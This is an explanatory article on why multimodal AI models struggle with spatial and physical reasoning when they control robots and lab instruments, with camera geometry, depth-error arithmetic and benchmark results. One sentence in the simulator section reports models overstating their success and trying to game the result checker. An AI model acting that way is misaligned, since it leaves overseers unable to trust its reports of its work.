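# Spatial and physical reasoning as a limit on AI models acting in the physical world

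## How a model turns camera images into physical action

General-purpose AI models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini take in images as well as text, and are called multimodal models or vision-language models. For several years, researchers have been connecting them to robot arms, walking robots, microscopes and laboratory pipetting robots, known as liquid handlers. To do anything useful through a machine, a model needs spatial reasoning, which means working out positions, distances, directions and shapes and how they change when something moves. It also needs physical reasoning, which means predicting what forces, contact, weight, liquids and heat will do.

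In August 2026 Anthropic, which develops Claude, announced the Model Hardware Standard, a common interface between AI models and laboratory equipment. Anthropic warned that because Claude learns about the physical world through text and images, "its spatial and physical reasoning have limitations that still require expert oversight". The announcement does not define expert oversight, but in a laboratory it would ordinarily mean a person who knows the apparatus, sets its limits, watches it run, interprets what happens and can step in.

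Anthropic's one example concerns only physical reasoning. At the drug company Genentech, Claude mistook errors caused by foaming samples for software bugs, and Buntz (2026), in *Anthropic wants Claude to run life sciences R&D*, adds that Claude's first response produced more foam. No account of the episode mentions a misjudged position or distance. Evidence for the warning about spatial reasoning has to come from other sources, starting with what a camera fails to record.

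### Why one picture does not fix depth

The simplest description of a camera treats the lens as a single point through which all the light passes, the pinhole model. Let X be an object's sideways distance from the camera's axis and Z its depth, the distance out from the camera along that axis. The object then appears at

u = fX/Z

pixels from the centre of the picture, where f is the focal length, also in pixels. Jiang, Holzel and colleagues (2026), in *Fisheye Stereo Vision*, write the same relation as r = f tan θ, with θ the angle at which the light arrives, and recommend it for cameras with a field of view of up to about 90 degrees.

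Dividing by Z removes depth information. With f = 600, a tube cap 1 cm wide at a distance of 30 cm spans 20 pixels, and so does a cap 2 cm wide at 60 cm. Every point along one line of sight lands on the same pixel, so no model, however capable, can recover the distance from that pixel alone.

People get round this with knowledge of the scene, such as the usual size of a tube or the surface it stands on, and models trained on photographs learn similar cues, which can be wrong. Zou and Marttinen (2026), in *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, checked two of them against photographs with depth measured by a sensor. Where two objects sat at clearly different heights in the picture, the lower one was closer in 76.3% of pairs. Where they differed clearly in apparent size, the larger one was closer in 58.1%. The height cue, the more reliable of the two, is useless when a camera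 looks straight down on a laboratory bench, because height in the picture then has nothing to do with distance.

### Two cameras and the width of a well

A second camera beside the first restores depth by triangulation. The same object appears at slightly different places in the two pictures, and the difference, called the disparity d, shrinks with distance: Z = fB/d, where B is the baseline, the gap between the cameras. Keselman, Woodfill and colleagues (2017), in *Intel® RealSense™ Stereoscopic Depth Cameras*, differentiate this to find how a matching error turns into a depth error:

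error in Z ≈ Z² × (disparity error) / (f × B)

With a focal length f of 600 pixels and a baseline B of 6 cm, f × B is 36 pixel-metres. At half a metre the disparity is 72 pixels, and a one-pixel mistake shifts the depth by 0.25/36 of a metre, or about 7 mm. At 2 m, four times as far away, the disparity is 18 pixels and the same mistake shifts the depth by about 11 cm, sixteen times as much.

Laboratories process small samples in bulk in a plastic tray called a 96-well plate. In Corning's plates, each well is 6.86 mm across at the top and 10.67 mm deep, and the centres of neighbouring wells are 9 mm apart. The one-pixel error at half a metre is therefore as large as the well is wide. Its effect depends on the camera's angle. With the camera directly overhead, the error is in height and is roughly two thirds of the well's depth. With the camera at 45 degrees, about 4.9 mm of the error is sideways,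 and a pipette tip that misses by that much along a row hits the plastic between two wells.

One pixel is a pessimistic figure, though. Keselman and colleagues measured a disparity error of about 0.1 pixel, which in the same example would give an error of 0.7 mm at half a metre and 1.1 cm at 2 m. They also found a steady offset from imperfect calibration, typically around 5 mm at 1 m, which averaging more pictures does not remove. Blank surfaces are also a problem because the two pictures contain nothing to match, so Intel's cameras project a pattern of infrared dots to add texture.

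Sideways position is much easier to estimate than depth. At half a metre, one pixel corresponds to 0.8 mm across the bench. The depth error is larger than the sideways error by a factor of Z/B, where Z is the distance to the object and B is the spacing between the cameras. That factor is about eight here, so a system can point to an object accurately enough and still misjudge how far to reach for it.

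### Patches and position codes

A depth camera produces a distance for each pixel it can match. A multimodal model usually receives ordinary colour pictures instead, and does not process them pixel by pixel. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Vision*, Claude processes an image in blocks of 28 by 28 pixels, each of which becomes one visual token. If the camera from the last example is half a metre above a plate, one block covers 23 mm in each direction, more than two and a half times the well spacing. Finer precision is still possible because a token is a long list of numbers, which can hold information about where an edge falls inside the block. The model must have learned in training to encode that information and use it.

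Most of what researchers know about what happens next comes from open models, whose internals they can inspect. *Grounding Isn't Knowing* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence. An image encoder cuts the picture into a grid of patches with W columns and lays them out in a single line, row by row, so the patch at row r and column c gets the number rW + c. The encoder turns each patch into a vector, and a connector converts the vectors into the form the language model uses. The language model then processes them together with the words of the question.

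Flattening the grid of image blocks into a line separates vertical neighbours. A picture of 1456 by 819 pixels gives 52 columns and 30 rows of 28-pixel blocks, so the block to the right of a given one comes next in the line, while the block directly beneath it comes 52 places later. To preserve the layout, the encoder attaches a position code to every patch. LLaVA-1.5 adds a learned vector for each place in the grid. Qwen2.5-VL rotates the vectors by angles proportional to row and column, so the result of comparing two patches depends on the displacement between them.

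Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, mirrored a picture's horizontal position codes without changing any pixels. On 84.3% to 93.2% of left–right questions, three models from different series then gave the same answer they give when the picture itself is flipped. Some of this effect comes from disruption, since shifting the codes by half the grid also changed most answers. But random shuffles changed more answers when they reversed the order of the two objects than when they kept it, which suggests that the models do get direction from the codes.

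A model may name an object correctly and then put it in the wrong place because of how its image encoder was trained. Many encoders learn to match a whole picture to a text description, and "a mug on a table" is correct wherever on the table the mug stands. *Spatial Reasoning is Not a Free Lunch* (Alam, Murali and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation by swapping the encoder of a small open model while keeping its language model and training procedure fixed. An encoder with a different training objective raised the score on a counting test from 47% to 74%, but the original encoder still scored best on three of the seven benchmarks. Adding two-dimensional position codes helped in some cases and hurt in others. The explanation is plausible, but these results support it only weakly.

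Liu and colleagues blanked out the tokens that covered an object, then asked the model to draw a box around the object and to state its relation to another object. Qwen2.5-VL's box score fell from 84.5% to 19.6%, but its relation score fell only from 96.1% to 94.8%. A model's correct answer that one object is to the left of another is therefore poor evidence that it can supply coordinates for a gripper.

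Sometimes spatial information is present inside the model but does not reach its answer. Zou and Marttinen trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal values, to tell which of two objects was closer. They then showed Qwen3-VL-8B rendered scenes in which height in the picture pointed to the wrong object. The probe was right on 99.0% of the scenes, and the model's own answers were right on 42.8%. A probe can pick up a signal that the model has no way of using, so they also strengthened the signal inside the model, and the share of correct answers rose to 71.4%. The same change had much less effect on Google's Gemma 4 models and made them worse on real photographs. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) covers a harder task, counting the blocks of every colour in a small three-dimensional object. A probe at the point where visual information enters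 the language model recovered all the counts for 65.0% of objects, while the model's answers were right for 3.0%. Further training of the language model alone, with the vision encoder frozen, raised the share of correct answers to 68.6%. At least for that task, the visual information had reached the language model, but the model had not learned to use it.

In its current guide, Anthropic describes Claude's coordinates as approximate and tells developers to verify them. In 2025 it said that Claude's spatial reasoning abilities were limited and that Claude might struggle with tasks such as reading an analogue clock face.

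### From the camera's reference frame to the robot's

A reference frame is the origin and set of axes used to give a position. A camera and a robot arm have different reference frames, so even an exact position in the camera's frame must be converted to the arm's frame before the arm can use it.

Suppose a camera hangs 60 cm above a bench and looks straight down at a point 40 cm in front of an arm's base. The top of the picture points away from the arm, the picture is 640 by 480 pixels, and f is again 600. The model outputs pixel (440, 180) for the cap of a tube. Under the convention in Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, the cap is 440 pixels from the left edge and 180 from the top, so it is 120 pixels right of the centre and 60 above it. A depth sensor measures the cap's depth as 0.50 m. By the pinhole relation, the cap is 120 × 0.50/600 = 0.10 m to the right of the camera's axis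 and 0.05 m towards the top of the picture.

The arm measures x forward from its base, y to the left and z upward from the bench. In its frame the cap is at

x = 0.40 + 0.05 = 0.45 m
y = −0.10 m
z = 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10 m

For a camera at any other angle, the same step is p(robot) = R × p(camera) + t, where R is a rotation and t is the camera's position in the robot's frame.

Small errors here have large effects. If the calculation doesn't account for the arm's y axis pointing left, the gripper goes to the wrong side, 20 cm from the tube. A depth estimate of 0.55 m puts the target 5 cm too low and 1 cm to the side. Knocking the camera by one degree shifts every calculated position at this distance by nearly 9 mm, or one well.

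Ordinary software can do the arithmetic. *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (2026) lists the camera-to-robot transformation and inverse kinematics (calculating the joint angles that bring a gripper to a given point) among the traditional tools that developers can give a model. The software around the model, its harness, can also introduce errors. Claude models with the lower resolution limit shrink a 1920-by-1080 picture to 1456 by 819 and return coordinates for the smaller version. An object 1,200 pixels from the left edge of the original comes back as 910, and a harness that doesn't convert this back to the original scale will send the arm to the wrong place even though the model located the object correctly.

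A model can also make mistakes with reference frames when it does no arithmetic. In *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 steered a four-legged robot through an office using a camera view with a crosshair at its centre. The model recognised a small trash can but judged that it was out of the way because it was left of the crosshair. The can was still within the width of the robot's path, and the model walked the robot into it.

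### What the model can command

How much of this a model must get right depends on its control interface, the set of commands through which it moves a device. Berman and colleagues used the first four interfaces below in their experiments, and the Model Hardware Standard provides the instrument drivers.

| Interface | What the model sends | What it can leave to other software |
|---|---|---|
| Torques | A turning force for each motor, moment by moment | Nothing |
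| Gripper movements | Seven numbers per step: a shift along three axes, a rotation about three, and the grip | Joint angles and motor control |
| Written code | A program that turns sensor readings into actions | Execution, at the machine's own speed |
| Supervision of a robot policy | An instruction or a walking speed, or a decision on a movement the policy proposes | Coordination of the joints |
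| Instrument drivers | Commands such as "get temperature" or "set temperature" | Everything inside the instrument |

The top two rows are direct control, in which the model chooses each low-level movement. Slow responses alone nearly rule out having a model set torques for a legged robot. Real-time control would require about 83 commands a second, but the models that Berman and colleagues tested produced one every few seconds, so the researchers paused the simulation while the model generated each command. Gripper movements are a more realistic choice for an arm bolted to a bench, because it can wait between commands without falling over. Writing code is another way around the delay. In tests of the Model Hardware Standard, Claude repeatedly adjusted a laser and watched the beam through a camera until it had worked out how the beam responded, then wrote a script that aligned the laser without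 Claude's involvement.

A robot policy is a separate trained network that turns observations or simple commands into coordinated movements. The model sends a walking robot's policy a speed and a direction. An arm's policy proposes each movement, and the model accepts, alters or replaces it. Berman and colleagues concluded that a model's score depends as much on the robot's body and the interface as on the model, so a result from one row of the table is weak evidence about another. Drivers still require geometry when a command moves a microscope stage or a robot arm, although setting a temperature involves none.

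*Understanding Robots* describes several shifts in the division of labour between general models and robot policies. In April 2022, Google's SayCan used a language model to break a request, such as cleaning up a spill, into steps, and left the movements to other software. A year later, Google researchers took a language model that could process images and trained it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations to create RT-2. This was the first vision-language-action model (VLA), a policy that maps camera images and an instruction directly to gripper movements. Its largest version had 55 billion parameters and issued only one to three commands a second. Later VLAs were smaller and faster. Physical Intelligence's first, π0, has 3.3 billion parameters and produces a second of movement in 73 milliseconds, though models of that size plan less well and adapt less easily to new settings. In September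 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that was good at choosing gripper positions itself but paused for several seconds between movements. In *Robot-Use Agents*, Isola (2026) lists the older objections to such direct control as slow responses, poor spatial intelligence and weak physical understanding. Isola thinks these limits are starting to disappear, but grants that dedicated systems still perform far better.

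### Four things that can fail

A robot arm may drop a tube for any of several reasons. Second Thoughts, in a survey of what general-purpose robots still lack, lists visual understanding, planning and dexterity as separate problems. For a model that works from camera images, it helps to divide visual understanding further into perception and spatial reasoning.

Perceiving means finding the right tube and its position in the image. A model fails at this if it mistakes a reflection for the object or misses a clear tube against a white bench. Reasoning about space means using correct positions to work out things like which way the gripper must turn or whether the arm will clear the rack. The trash can is an example of this, because the model had detected it. Planning means choosing and ordering the steps, such as taking off the cap before lowering the pipette. Contact occurs when the gripper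 touches the tube, and the outcome depends on friction, force and the shape of the fingers. Even with a correct plan and exact coordinates, the robot can drop the tube if its grip is too loose.

A model needs physical reasoning mainly for planning and contact, but also to explain why something went wrong. With the foam at Genentech, the model didn't know that bubbles need a physical remedy, and better vision or a depth sensor would not have supplied that knowledge.

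An overall success rate combines all of these with slow responses and faults in the harness. Berman and colleagues therefore also recorded how often each model touched the object, grasped it and put it where it belonged. These counts show how far an attempt got but not why it failed. A gripper may miss a tube because of a bad depth estimate, a wrong sign in the coordinates or a bumped camera. To tell these causes apart, an experimenter has to supply one piece of correct information, such as the tube's true coordinates, and see whether the arm then picks up the tube.

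## Tests that ask questions about images

Testing a model without a robot is a cheaper way to isolate its spatial reasoning. The model receives one or more pictures and a question whose answer the researchers already know, often from measured or computer-generated geometry. A loose grip, a slow response or a badly calibrated arm cannot lower the score, but failing to recognise an object in the picture still can.

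Most questions offer four options, so random guessing scores about 25%, called the chance level. A model that can solve a share k of the questions and guesses at random on the rest scores k + (1 − k)/4 on average, so a score of 55% corresponds to solving about 40% of the questions. Researchers also give the questions to people, partly to check that the pictures contain enough information to answer them.

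### What each kind of question isolates

The examples in the table follow the designs of three benchmarks. *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?* (Ramakrishnan, Wijmans and colleagues, 2025) introduces SPACE, which is based on psychologists' tests of spatial ability. *SpaceCast-Bench* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) contains questions about scanned rooms, most of them about changes that the pictures never show. *Reconstruction as Spatial Evaluation* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReconSpatial, which uses photographs of rooms, tabletops and outdoor scenes.

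| Type | Example | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Depth order | Which object is nearer to the camera? | The order of distances, without a figure in metres |
| Relative direction | From the camera's viewpoint, in which direction is the chair from the desk? | Position on the floor plan, as opposed to position in the picture |
| Occlusion | With the tap gone, is the soap bottle unoccluded, occluded or not visible? | Which surfaces block a line of sight |
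| Mental rotation | Which of four block figures is the reference figure after a turn? | Turning a shape in the imagination |
| Change of viewpoint | You stand at the bat and face the book. At what clockwise angle is the apple? | Converting between reference frames |
| Predicting a move | The table moves east. In which direction is the mouse from the bottle? | Carrying a change through to everything it affects |

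SPACE also has a text version of the viewpoint question, in which numbers in a grid stand for objects. In one item, object 3 is in the top row, fifth column; object 6 is in the fifth row, first column; and object 7 is in the top row, seventh column. The model must imagine standing at 3, facing 6, and give the clockwise angle to 7. If the top of the grid is north, object 6 is south-west of 3, at a bearing of 225 degrees, and object 7 is due east, at 90 degrees. The answer is 90 − 225 = −135 degrees. A robot's software does the same kind of conversion when it turns a position in the camera's frame into one in the arm's frame.

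### Reading a scene as it stands

Models available in 2024 did badly on SPACE. With pictures, GPT-4o scored 33% on mental rotation and 27% on changes of viewpoint, while people scored 79% and 80%. After a video tour of a simulated environment, it chose the correct direction to a landmark 32% of the time, against 83% for people. In one task that also involves some physical reasoning, the model sees a partly filled container and must pick the picture that shows the water correctly after the container tilts. GPT-4o scored highest among the models, at 59%, but people scored 94%.

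SPACE mostly uses drawn shapes and simple simulated environments. In *SPATIALAB*, Wasi, Faisal and colleagues (2026) instead used cluttered photographs that they took themselves or collected from the web. The average picture contains about 21 objects, 12 of them partly hidden. They tested more than 25 models from 2025 or earlier on their benchmark, SpatiaLab, which has 1,400 questions in six categories and 30 subcategories. In the multiple-choice version, the best model, the open model InternVL3.5-72B, scored 54.9%, compared with 87.6% for people. When the models had to answer in their own words, the best, GPT-5-mini, scored 40.9%, compared with 64.9% for people.

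| Category | InternVL3.5-72B, multiple choice | People, multiple choice | GPT-5-mini, own words | People, own words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D geometry | 50.0% | 93.7% | 45.4% | 73.5% |
| Depth and occlusion | 57.1% | 74.1% | 34.8% | 50.2% |
| Orientation | 53.5% | 91.6% | 37.1% | 70.3% |
| Relative positioning | 66.0% | 91.5% | 49.5% | 69.8% |
| Size and scale | 49.2% | 88.9% | 42.5% | 65.5% |
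| Navigation | 54.9% | 87.8% | 37.1% | 62.9% |

The multiple-choice gap is smallest for depth and occlusion, at 17 points, largely because people found those questions hard too, and largest for 3D geometry, at 44 points. The averages also combine very uneven scores, which for open models ranged from 81% on corner and angle positions to 2% on object rotation. Guessing would give about 25%, so a score of 2% suggests that something was steering the model towards wrong options. Even models tuned for reasoning or spatial tasks often scored below 55% on questions about gravity and stability, which are closer to physical reasoning.

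Scores also depend on whether the model is given answer options. GPT-5-mini scored 54.3% with options and 40.9% without them. Guessing could explain the whole difference, because the formula above, which corrects for guessing, reduces 54.3% to 39%. The same calculation gives InternVL3.5-72B about 40%, but it scored only 23.4% without options, so the options must have helped it in some other way, perhaps by ruling out answers it would otherwise have given. The scores without options are more relevant to a robot controller, which has no list of four coordinates to choose from.

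### Predicting what a move will change

A robot alters the scene it works in, so it has to know where things will be afterwards. SpaceCast-Bench tests this with 3,862 questions about 182 scanned rooms. Of the questions, 1,368 leave the room unchanged, 1,709 move or remove one object, and 785 turn the whole room around the camera. Li and colleagues used each room's geometry to make the change in software and compute the correct answer, while the model saw only pictures from before the change. In 13 of the 16 question types, the first picture shows some of the relevant objects, the last picture shows the others, and the pictures in between connect the two views.

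Gemini 3.5 Flash scored highest of the 21 models, at 58.0%, compared with 87.2% for people and 25.9% for random answers. It scored 67.1% on unchanged rooms, 45.3% after a change to one object and 69.4% after a rotation of the whole room. Scores also depended on the relation being tested. Qwen3.7-Plus, which came third overall with 55.3%, scored 80.4% on which objects would move together, 57.2% on occlusion, 53.0% on direction and 51.4% on distance. Its direction scores were 48.3% from an object's own viewpoint, 53.9% from the camera's viewpoint and 58.4% on compass directions.

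Li and colleagues diagnosed two problems from a set of example failures. The first is that models reconstruct the scene only shallowly. They rely on prominent foreground objects, or on left and right in the picture, instead of working out a floor plan, and they seldom combine the views into a single layout. The second is that models cannot work out how a change would affect the scene, even when they have located the objects correctly. In the soap-bottle example, models treated the tap as the only obstruction and concluded that removing it would leave the bottle fully visible, although other objects also hid part of it.

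This can go wrong at several steps, as the example of the moved table shows. A computer mouse rests on the table, and the task is to give its compass direction from a bottle after the table moves. Suppose, for illustration, that the mouse starts 1 m west and 0.3 m north of the bottle, which counts as west when directions are divided into 45-degree sectors. The table then moves 1 m east.

1. The model has to place the mouse and the bottle on one floor plan, using the camera's stated compass heading to turn left and right into east and west.
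2. It has to notice that the mouse will travel with the table and the bottle will not.
3. It adds the movement to the position of the mouse: −1 m + 1 m = 0 m from west to east, and still 0.3 m north.
4. It reads off the new direction, which is north.

A model answers "west" if it fails to account for the mouse's movement, and "east" if it confuses the table's movement with the final relation. Li and colleagues saw both mistakes, and some models relied instead on the general arrangement of the room. The first mistake is surprising because the better models can usually identify which objects move together when asked directly. They seem to have this information but fail to apply it as one step of a longer problem.

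Turning a whole room is easier for a model than moving one table, perhaps because the turn doesn't require knowing any distances. A quarter turn of the room rotates every direction by 90 degrees, so the model can get the new direction from the original one. When the table moves, the answer depends on how far it moves compared with the original gap. If the mouse had started 3 m west of the bottle, it would still be to the west after the move.

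Other benchmarks show similar gaps between models and people when the task is to predict movement. *CausalSpatial* tests predictions of whether moving an object will cause a collision, whether the object will fit, what it will hide and what path it will take. GPT-5 scored 54%, while people scored 84%.

### Scores of models released since September 2026

Other researchers have tested the newest flagship models, which Li and colleagues did not. GPT-6 Astra came first of 18 models on ReconSpatial, scoring 89.1% on depth order and 53.6% on depth in metres. Wu and colleagues also had models reconstruct whole scenes by giving the centre, size and heading of a box around each object. One score covers relative layout and another covers size and position. Part of the second score falls to zero if the reconstruction is twice or half the true scale. GPT-6 Astra scored 81.4% on layout and 58.7% on size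 and position, where the next-best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 41.5%.

The second score matters more for a robot. A reconstruction that is 10% too large keeps every object in the right order and direction, but it places a tube that is 50 cm away at 55 cm.

Progress has been fast on some tests and slow on others. On MindCube-Tiny, which asks models to work out the layout of a scene from a few views, *SpatialOPSD* (2026) reported 56.3% for GPT-5 and 70.9% for Gemini 3 Pro. A month later, *S-Mind* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reported 84.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 83.9% for Claude Opus 5.5. On ViewSpatial, which asks about directions from the viewpoint of the camera or of a person in the scene, the same papers reported 45.6% for GPT-5, 57.0% for GPT-6 Astra and 56.0% for Claude Opus 5.5. Fu and colleagues ran the newer models at a low reasoning setting, so their best scores may be higher.

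Models also struggle with changes of viewpoint on another test, City-Cube, which has separate questions on general knowledge and on perspective. *SpatialSkill* (2026) includes results showing that the best model was within about 5 points of people on the knowledge questions but scored 51.9% on the perspective questions, compared with 87.4% for people.

*Same Space or Not* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has 1,000 questions, each showing four pictures of a room. One picture was taken after someone changed an object or mirrored the room, and the model must pick it out. GPT-6 Astra Pro scored 39.7% and people scored 83.3%. The model was right 92% of the time when two objects had swapped places, but only 27% when an object had moved and 7% when one had rotated. People scored 76% on the rotated objects.

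The 7% is far below chance because Cao and colleagues included views of the unchanged room that look different due to the camera's angle or something blocking the view, and models tended to pick those. When the researchers replaced the misleading view with a clear frontal one in an earlier trial, GPT-6 Astra Pro's score on moved objects rose from below 30% to above 60%. The model can often see that an object has moved, but has trouble telling a change in the room from a change in the camera's position.

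### Proposed causes and the evidence for them

A common explanation is that models learn from still images with captions, which rarely state distances or angles. Wasi and colleagues blame training that rewards plausible text and includes little supervision on geometry. Ramakrishnan and colleagues point out that models learn without a body, whereas research on animals and children links spatial ability to moving around. Training on spatial questions raised the score of a small open model, Qwen3-VL-4B, from 34.0% to 65.7% on SpaceCast-Bench. But the six models tested there that other developers had already trained for spatial tasks scored only 25.7% to 29.1%, close to chance. Those models should have done better if missing data were the whole problem, so the kind of spatial data probably matters as much as the amount.

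Too little attention to position does not seem to explain models' errors about left and right within a single picture, since Cui and colleagues could reverse most answers by mirroring the position codes. The trouble may start when a model has to combine pictures or adopt a new viewpoint. Fu and colleagues trained probes to read three-dimensional positions from inside the small open model Qwen3.5-4B. The probes recovered 61% of the points in the first picture, but only 11% of the points in the other pictures, whose positions had to be given in the first camera's frame. Ordinary training on spatial questions raised the 11% to at most 16%.

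A second experiment tested separately whether the models represented a spatial relation and whether they rotated it to a new viewpoint. When the probe read the relation between two objects from inside the model and software rotated it to the viewpoint in the question, the result was right in 95% of cases. When the probe instead looked for a relation the model had already rotated, it was right in 33% of cases at the model's first mention of the objects and 47% at the last. So these models represented the relation but mostly left it in the camera's viewpoint. That fits the low scores on perspective questions, although Fu and colleagues probed only small open models.

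Researchers can also give a model the correct geometry and see how much its score improves. People found the viewpoint question in SPACE about equally hard as a picture and as a grid of numbers, scoring 80% and 75%, but GPT-4V scored 28.0% with pictures and 67.5% with numbers. When Li and colleagues supplied the layout of the room as text, proprietary models' scores rose by 30.7 points on average. In navigation questions, Wu and colleagues replaced the maps that models had drawn with correct ones, and success rose by 55 to 70 percentage points. For strong models, the larger problem seems to be getting the layout from the pictures, and the reasoning that follows is often sound.

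Giving models exact camera positions raised their accuracy from 24% to 61% on 100 questions from *Same Space or Not*, still well below people's score on the full test. Asking models to reason step by step brought no consistent gain on SpatiaLab or SpaceCast-Bench. Wasi and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning often made answers worse, because the model reasoned from a mistaken reading of the picture.

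### From an answer to an action

A model may answer correctly without correctly understanding the scene. Cao and colleagues checked the explanations that came with correct answers and found that 29.5% were false or insufficient. High scores may also fail to carry over to new images. In *Sophon* (2026), open models with 7 billion parameters that score 85% to 94% on older benchmarks dropped to near chance on newly generated scenes, and some gave the same answer every time. Three flagship models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, scored around 80% on the same scenes.

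Even a well-founded answer may be too coarse to act on. SpaceCast-Bench sorts distances into four groups, and the first covers everything under 1 m. Almost every pair of objects on a laboratory bench would fall into that group, so a model could answer perfectly and still be unable to estimate how far to lower a pipette. The benchmark also moves objects in software without simulating friction or deformation, so it is a weak test of physical reasoning.

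To move an object safely, a robot also needs to predict what will happen on the way to the final position, because its arm can hit something. *From Perception to Simulation* (2026) compares questions about a final state with questions about the steps leading to it, and most models did worse on the steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 58.9% across all the questions, 16 points below people.

A wrong answer, on the other hand, may do no harm if the model can look again. These tests usually use fixed pictures, but a robot can move its camera to get the kind of frontal view that helped GPT-6 Astra Pro so much. It can also make a small movement, check the result and correct any error, which is called working in a closed loop.

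That only works if the model interprets the new picture correctly. *RoTA-Bench* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2026) let models rotate an abstract solid until its outline matched a target, with a new picture after every turn and up to 48 decisions. Twenty undergraduates succeeded in every attempt. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded in 17% of attempts, GPT-6 Astra in 10% and Claude Opus 5 in none. GPT-5.6 Sol saw 80% of each object's surface on average, close to the students' 83%. But only 59% of its turns were in a direction that could bring the object closer to its correct orientation, compared with 84% for people and 54% for random turns.

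One reason may be that the model judged its progress by the picture. From identical starting positions, 19% of GPT-5.6 Sol's turns made the outlines overlap more while taking the object further from its correct orientation, compared with 11% of people's turns. Ma and colleagues also wrote a simple program that always chose the turn with the greatest immediate overlap. It solved only 39% of the tasks, while a program that used the true orientation solved them all. A model that steers a gripper by matching camera pictures could make the same mistake, turning the gripper away from the angle it needs while the pictures appear to match better.

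## Tests in which models control simulated robots

In these tests, a model sends a command to a simulated robot, a physics program calculates how the robot and the objects around it move, and the model receives new camera pictures. The model's mistakes change the scene it has to work in, whereas a wrong answer to a question about a picture usually has no effect on the next question. If the robot knocks a cup over, for example, the cup stays on its side until the robot picks it up.

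### What a simulator adds and leaves out

A simulator can give every model the same room, lighting and objects, and restore them exactly after a failure. It also stores every object's position, so it can check whether a dish is in a rack without relying on the model's report. In *Gym-Anything for Robotics* (2026), general-purpose models controlling simulated robots often overstated their success, and some tried to game the program that checked their results.

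Simulated runs are also easier to repeat than real ones, which are slow and expensive. More runs give a more precise estimate of a robot's success rate. In an example from NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment*, a robot succeeds in 90% of 70 runs, and the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is 80.5% to 95.9%. With 1,030 runs, the interval narrows to 88.0% to 91.8%. By the same method, ten successes in ten runs are compatible with a true rate as low as 69%.

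Simulators leave out much of what makes real machines unpredictable. A Fauna Robotics robot could walk on almost every surface but tripped on a textured, high-friction carpet, according to Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs*. Real cameras add noise, glare and calibration errors that simulated ones usually leave out. Some simulations also stop time between commands, as Berman and colleagues' did.

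NVIDIA found that robot policies ranked in much the same order in its simulator as in a benchmark on real robots. This supports using simulation to compare policies, but a policy can keep its rank and still succeed less often on a real robot than in simulation.

### A humanoid doing household tasks

In November 2026 Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, had nine models control a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The firm's *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes the test, AA-Robotics-Sim. The models moved the robot by writing and running code, while a separate controller kept it balanced. Each model practiced each of ten tasks five times and kept only the notes and code it wrote. It then faced ten new scenes per task, with different rooms, lighting, layouts and details, such as the melody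 to play or the shelf to use.

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71.0 out of 100, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 57.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol scored 53.7. Scores are rising quickly. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* lists 46.1 for September's GPT-6 Astra and 29.1 for Claude Fable 5.1.

These scores include partial credit for progress towards a goal that the robot did not reach. GPT-6.2 Astra met the whole goal in 61 of its 100 scored runs, which earned it 6,100 of its 7,100 points. The other 1,000 came from its 39 failed runs, an average of about 26 points each. Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43 runs and averaged about 25 points in its 57 failed runs. Partial credit separates a robot that nearly succeeds from one that never gets started, but the success rate is more useful to anyone who needs the job done.

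The average also hides very large differences between tasks.

| Task | Condition for full success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Walking to a goal | The robot arrives without moving a package | All nine models succeeded in every run |
| Toy piano | The last key presses match the melody | Most models succeeded in most runs, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all ten |
| Abacus | The beads show the correct sum | GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all ten runs |
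| Conveyor | The part sits fully in place on a cart, with the hand open | GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all ten runs |
| Dishwasher | The dish rests in the rack, with the hands away | 5 successes in 90 runs |
| Laundry | Every piece is in the drum | No run ended with even one piece in the drum |

Models already show some of the spatial skills in this test reliably, in two tasks that don't require a grip. To walk past packages without moving them, a model has to choose a route and allow for the robot's width, which Claude Opus 4.6 failed to do with the trash can. To play the piano, it has to bring a finger down on the right key.

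The weak results come from tasks in which the hands must pick something up. Laurente-Ticong reports that the researchers identified grasping as a persistent problem. In every successful attempt to put a box on a shelf, the robot pressed the box between its palms without closing its fingers around it. That works for a box, but not for a plate lying flat on a table or a shirt draped over a chair. Cloth is also difficult because it changes shape as the hand lifts it.

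But grasping is partly spatial too. The model has to choose where the fingers go and at what angle they approach before force and friction determine whether the plate stays in the hand. The dishwasher task also requires turning the plate to fit the rack. The 85 failures could therefore include plates that the robot never lifted and plates that it lifted but put in the wrong place. The walking and piano results make a general inability to locate things unlikely, and the trick with the palms suggests that grip was the problem, but only a count of the plates lifted would settle the question.

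In a separate experiment, Artificial Analysis made the dish breakable and told the models that it was fragile. Seven models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, still broke it at least once. Excess force, a drop or a collision can break a dish, so this result is better evidence of limits in physical reasoning and control than of trouble locating objects.

A similar contrast appears on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks for robot arms. Understanding Robots found that GPT-6 Astra did very well on tasks that need some general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number, but struggled with tasks that need precise movements, such as inserting tubes into a rack, a routine laboratory task. GPT-6 Astra briefly led the ranking, but another model might have been first if the set had included a couple more precision tasks.

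### Whole jobs, with and without a robot body

Most tasks in AA-Robotics-Sim have one short goal. Robots' Last Exam, which opened to the public on 28 November 2026, tests models on whole jobs, such as making a latte or scanning goods at a till. The model gets a description of what it has to deliver but no list of steps. The simulator calculates how liquid fills a cup and how coffee grounds pack together, and the organisers' software checks the finished product.

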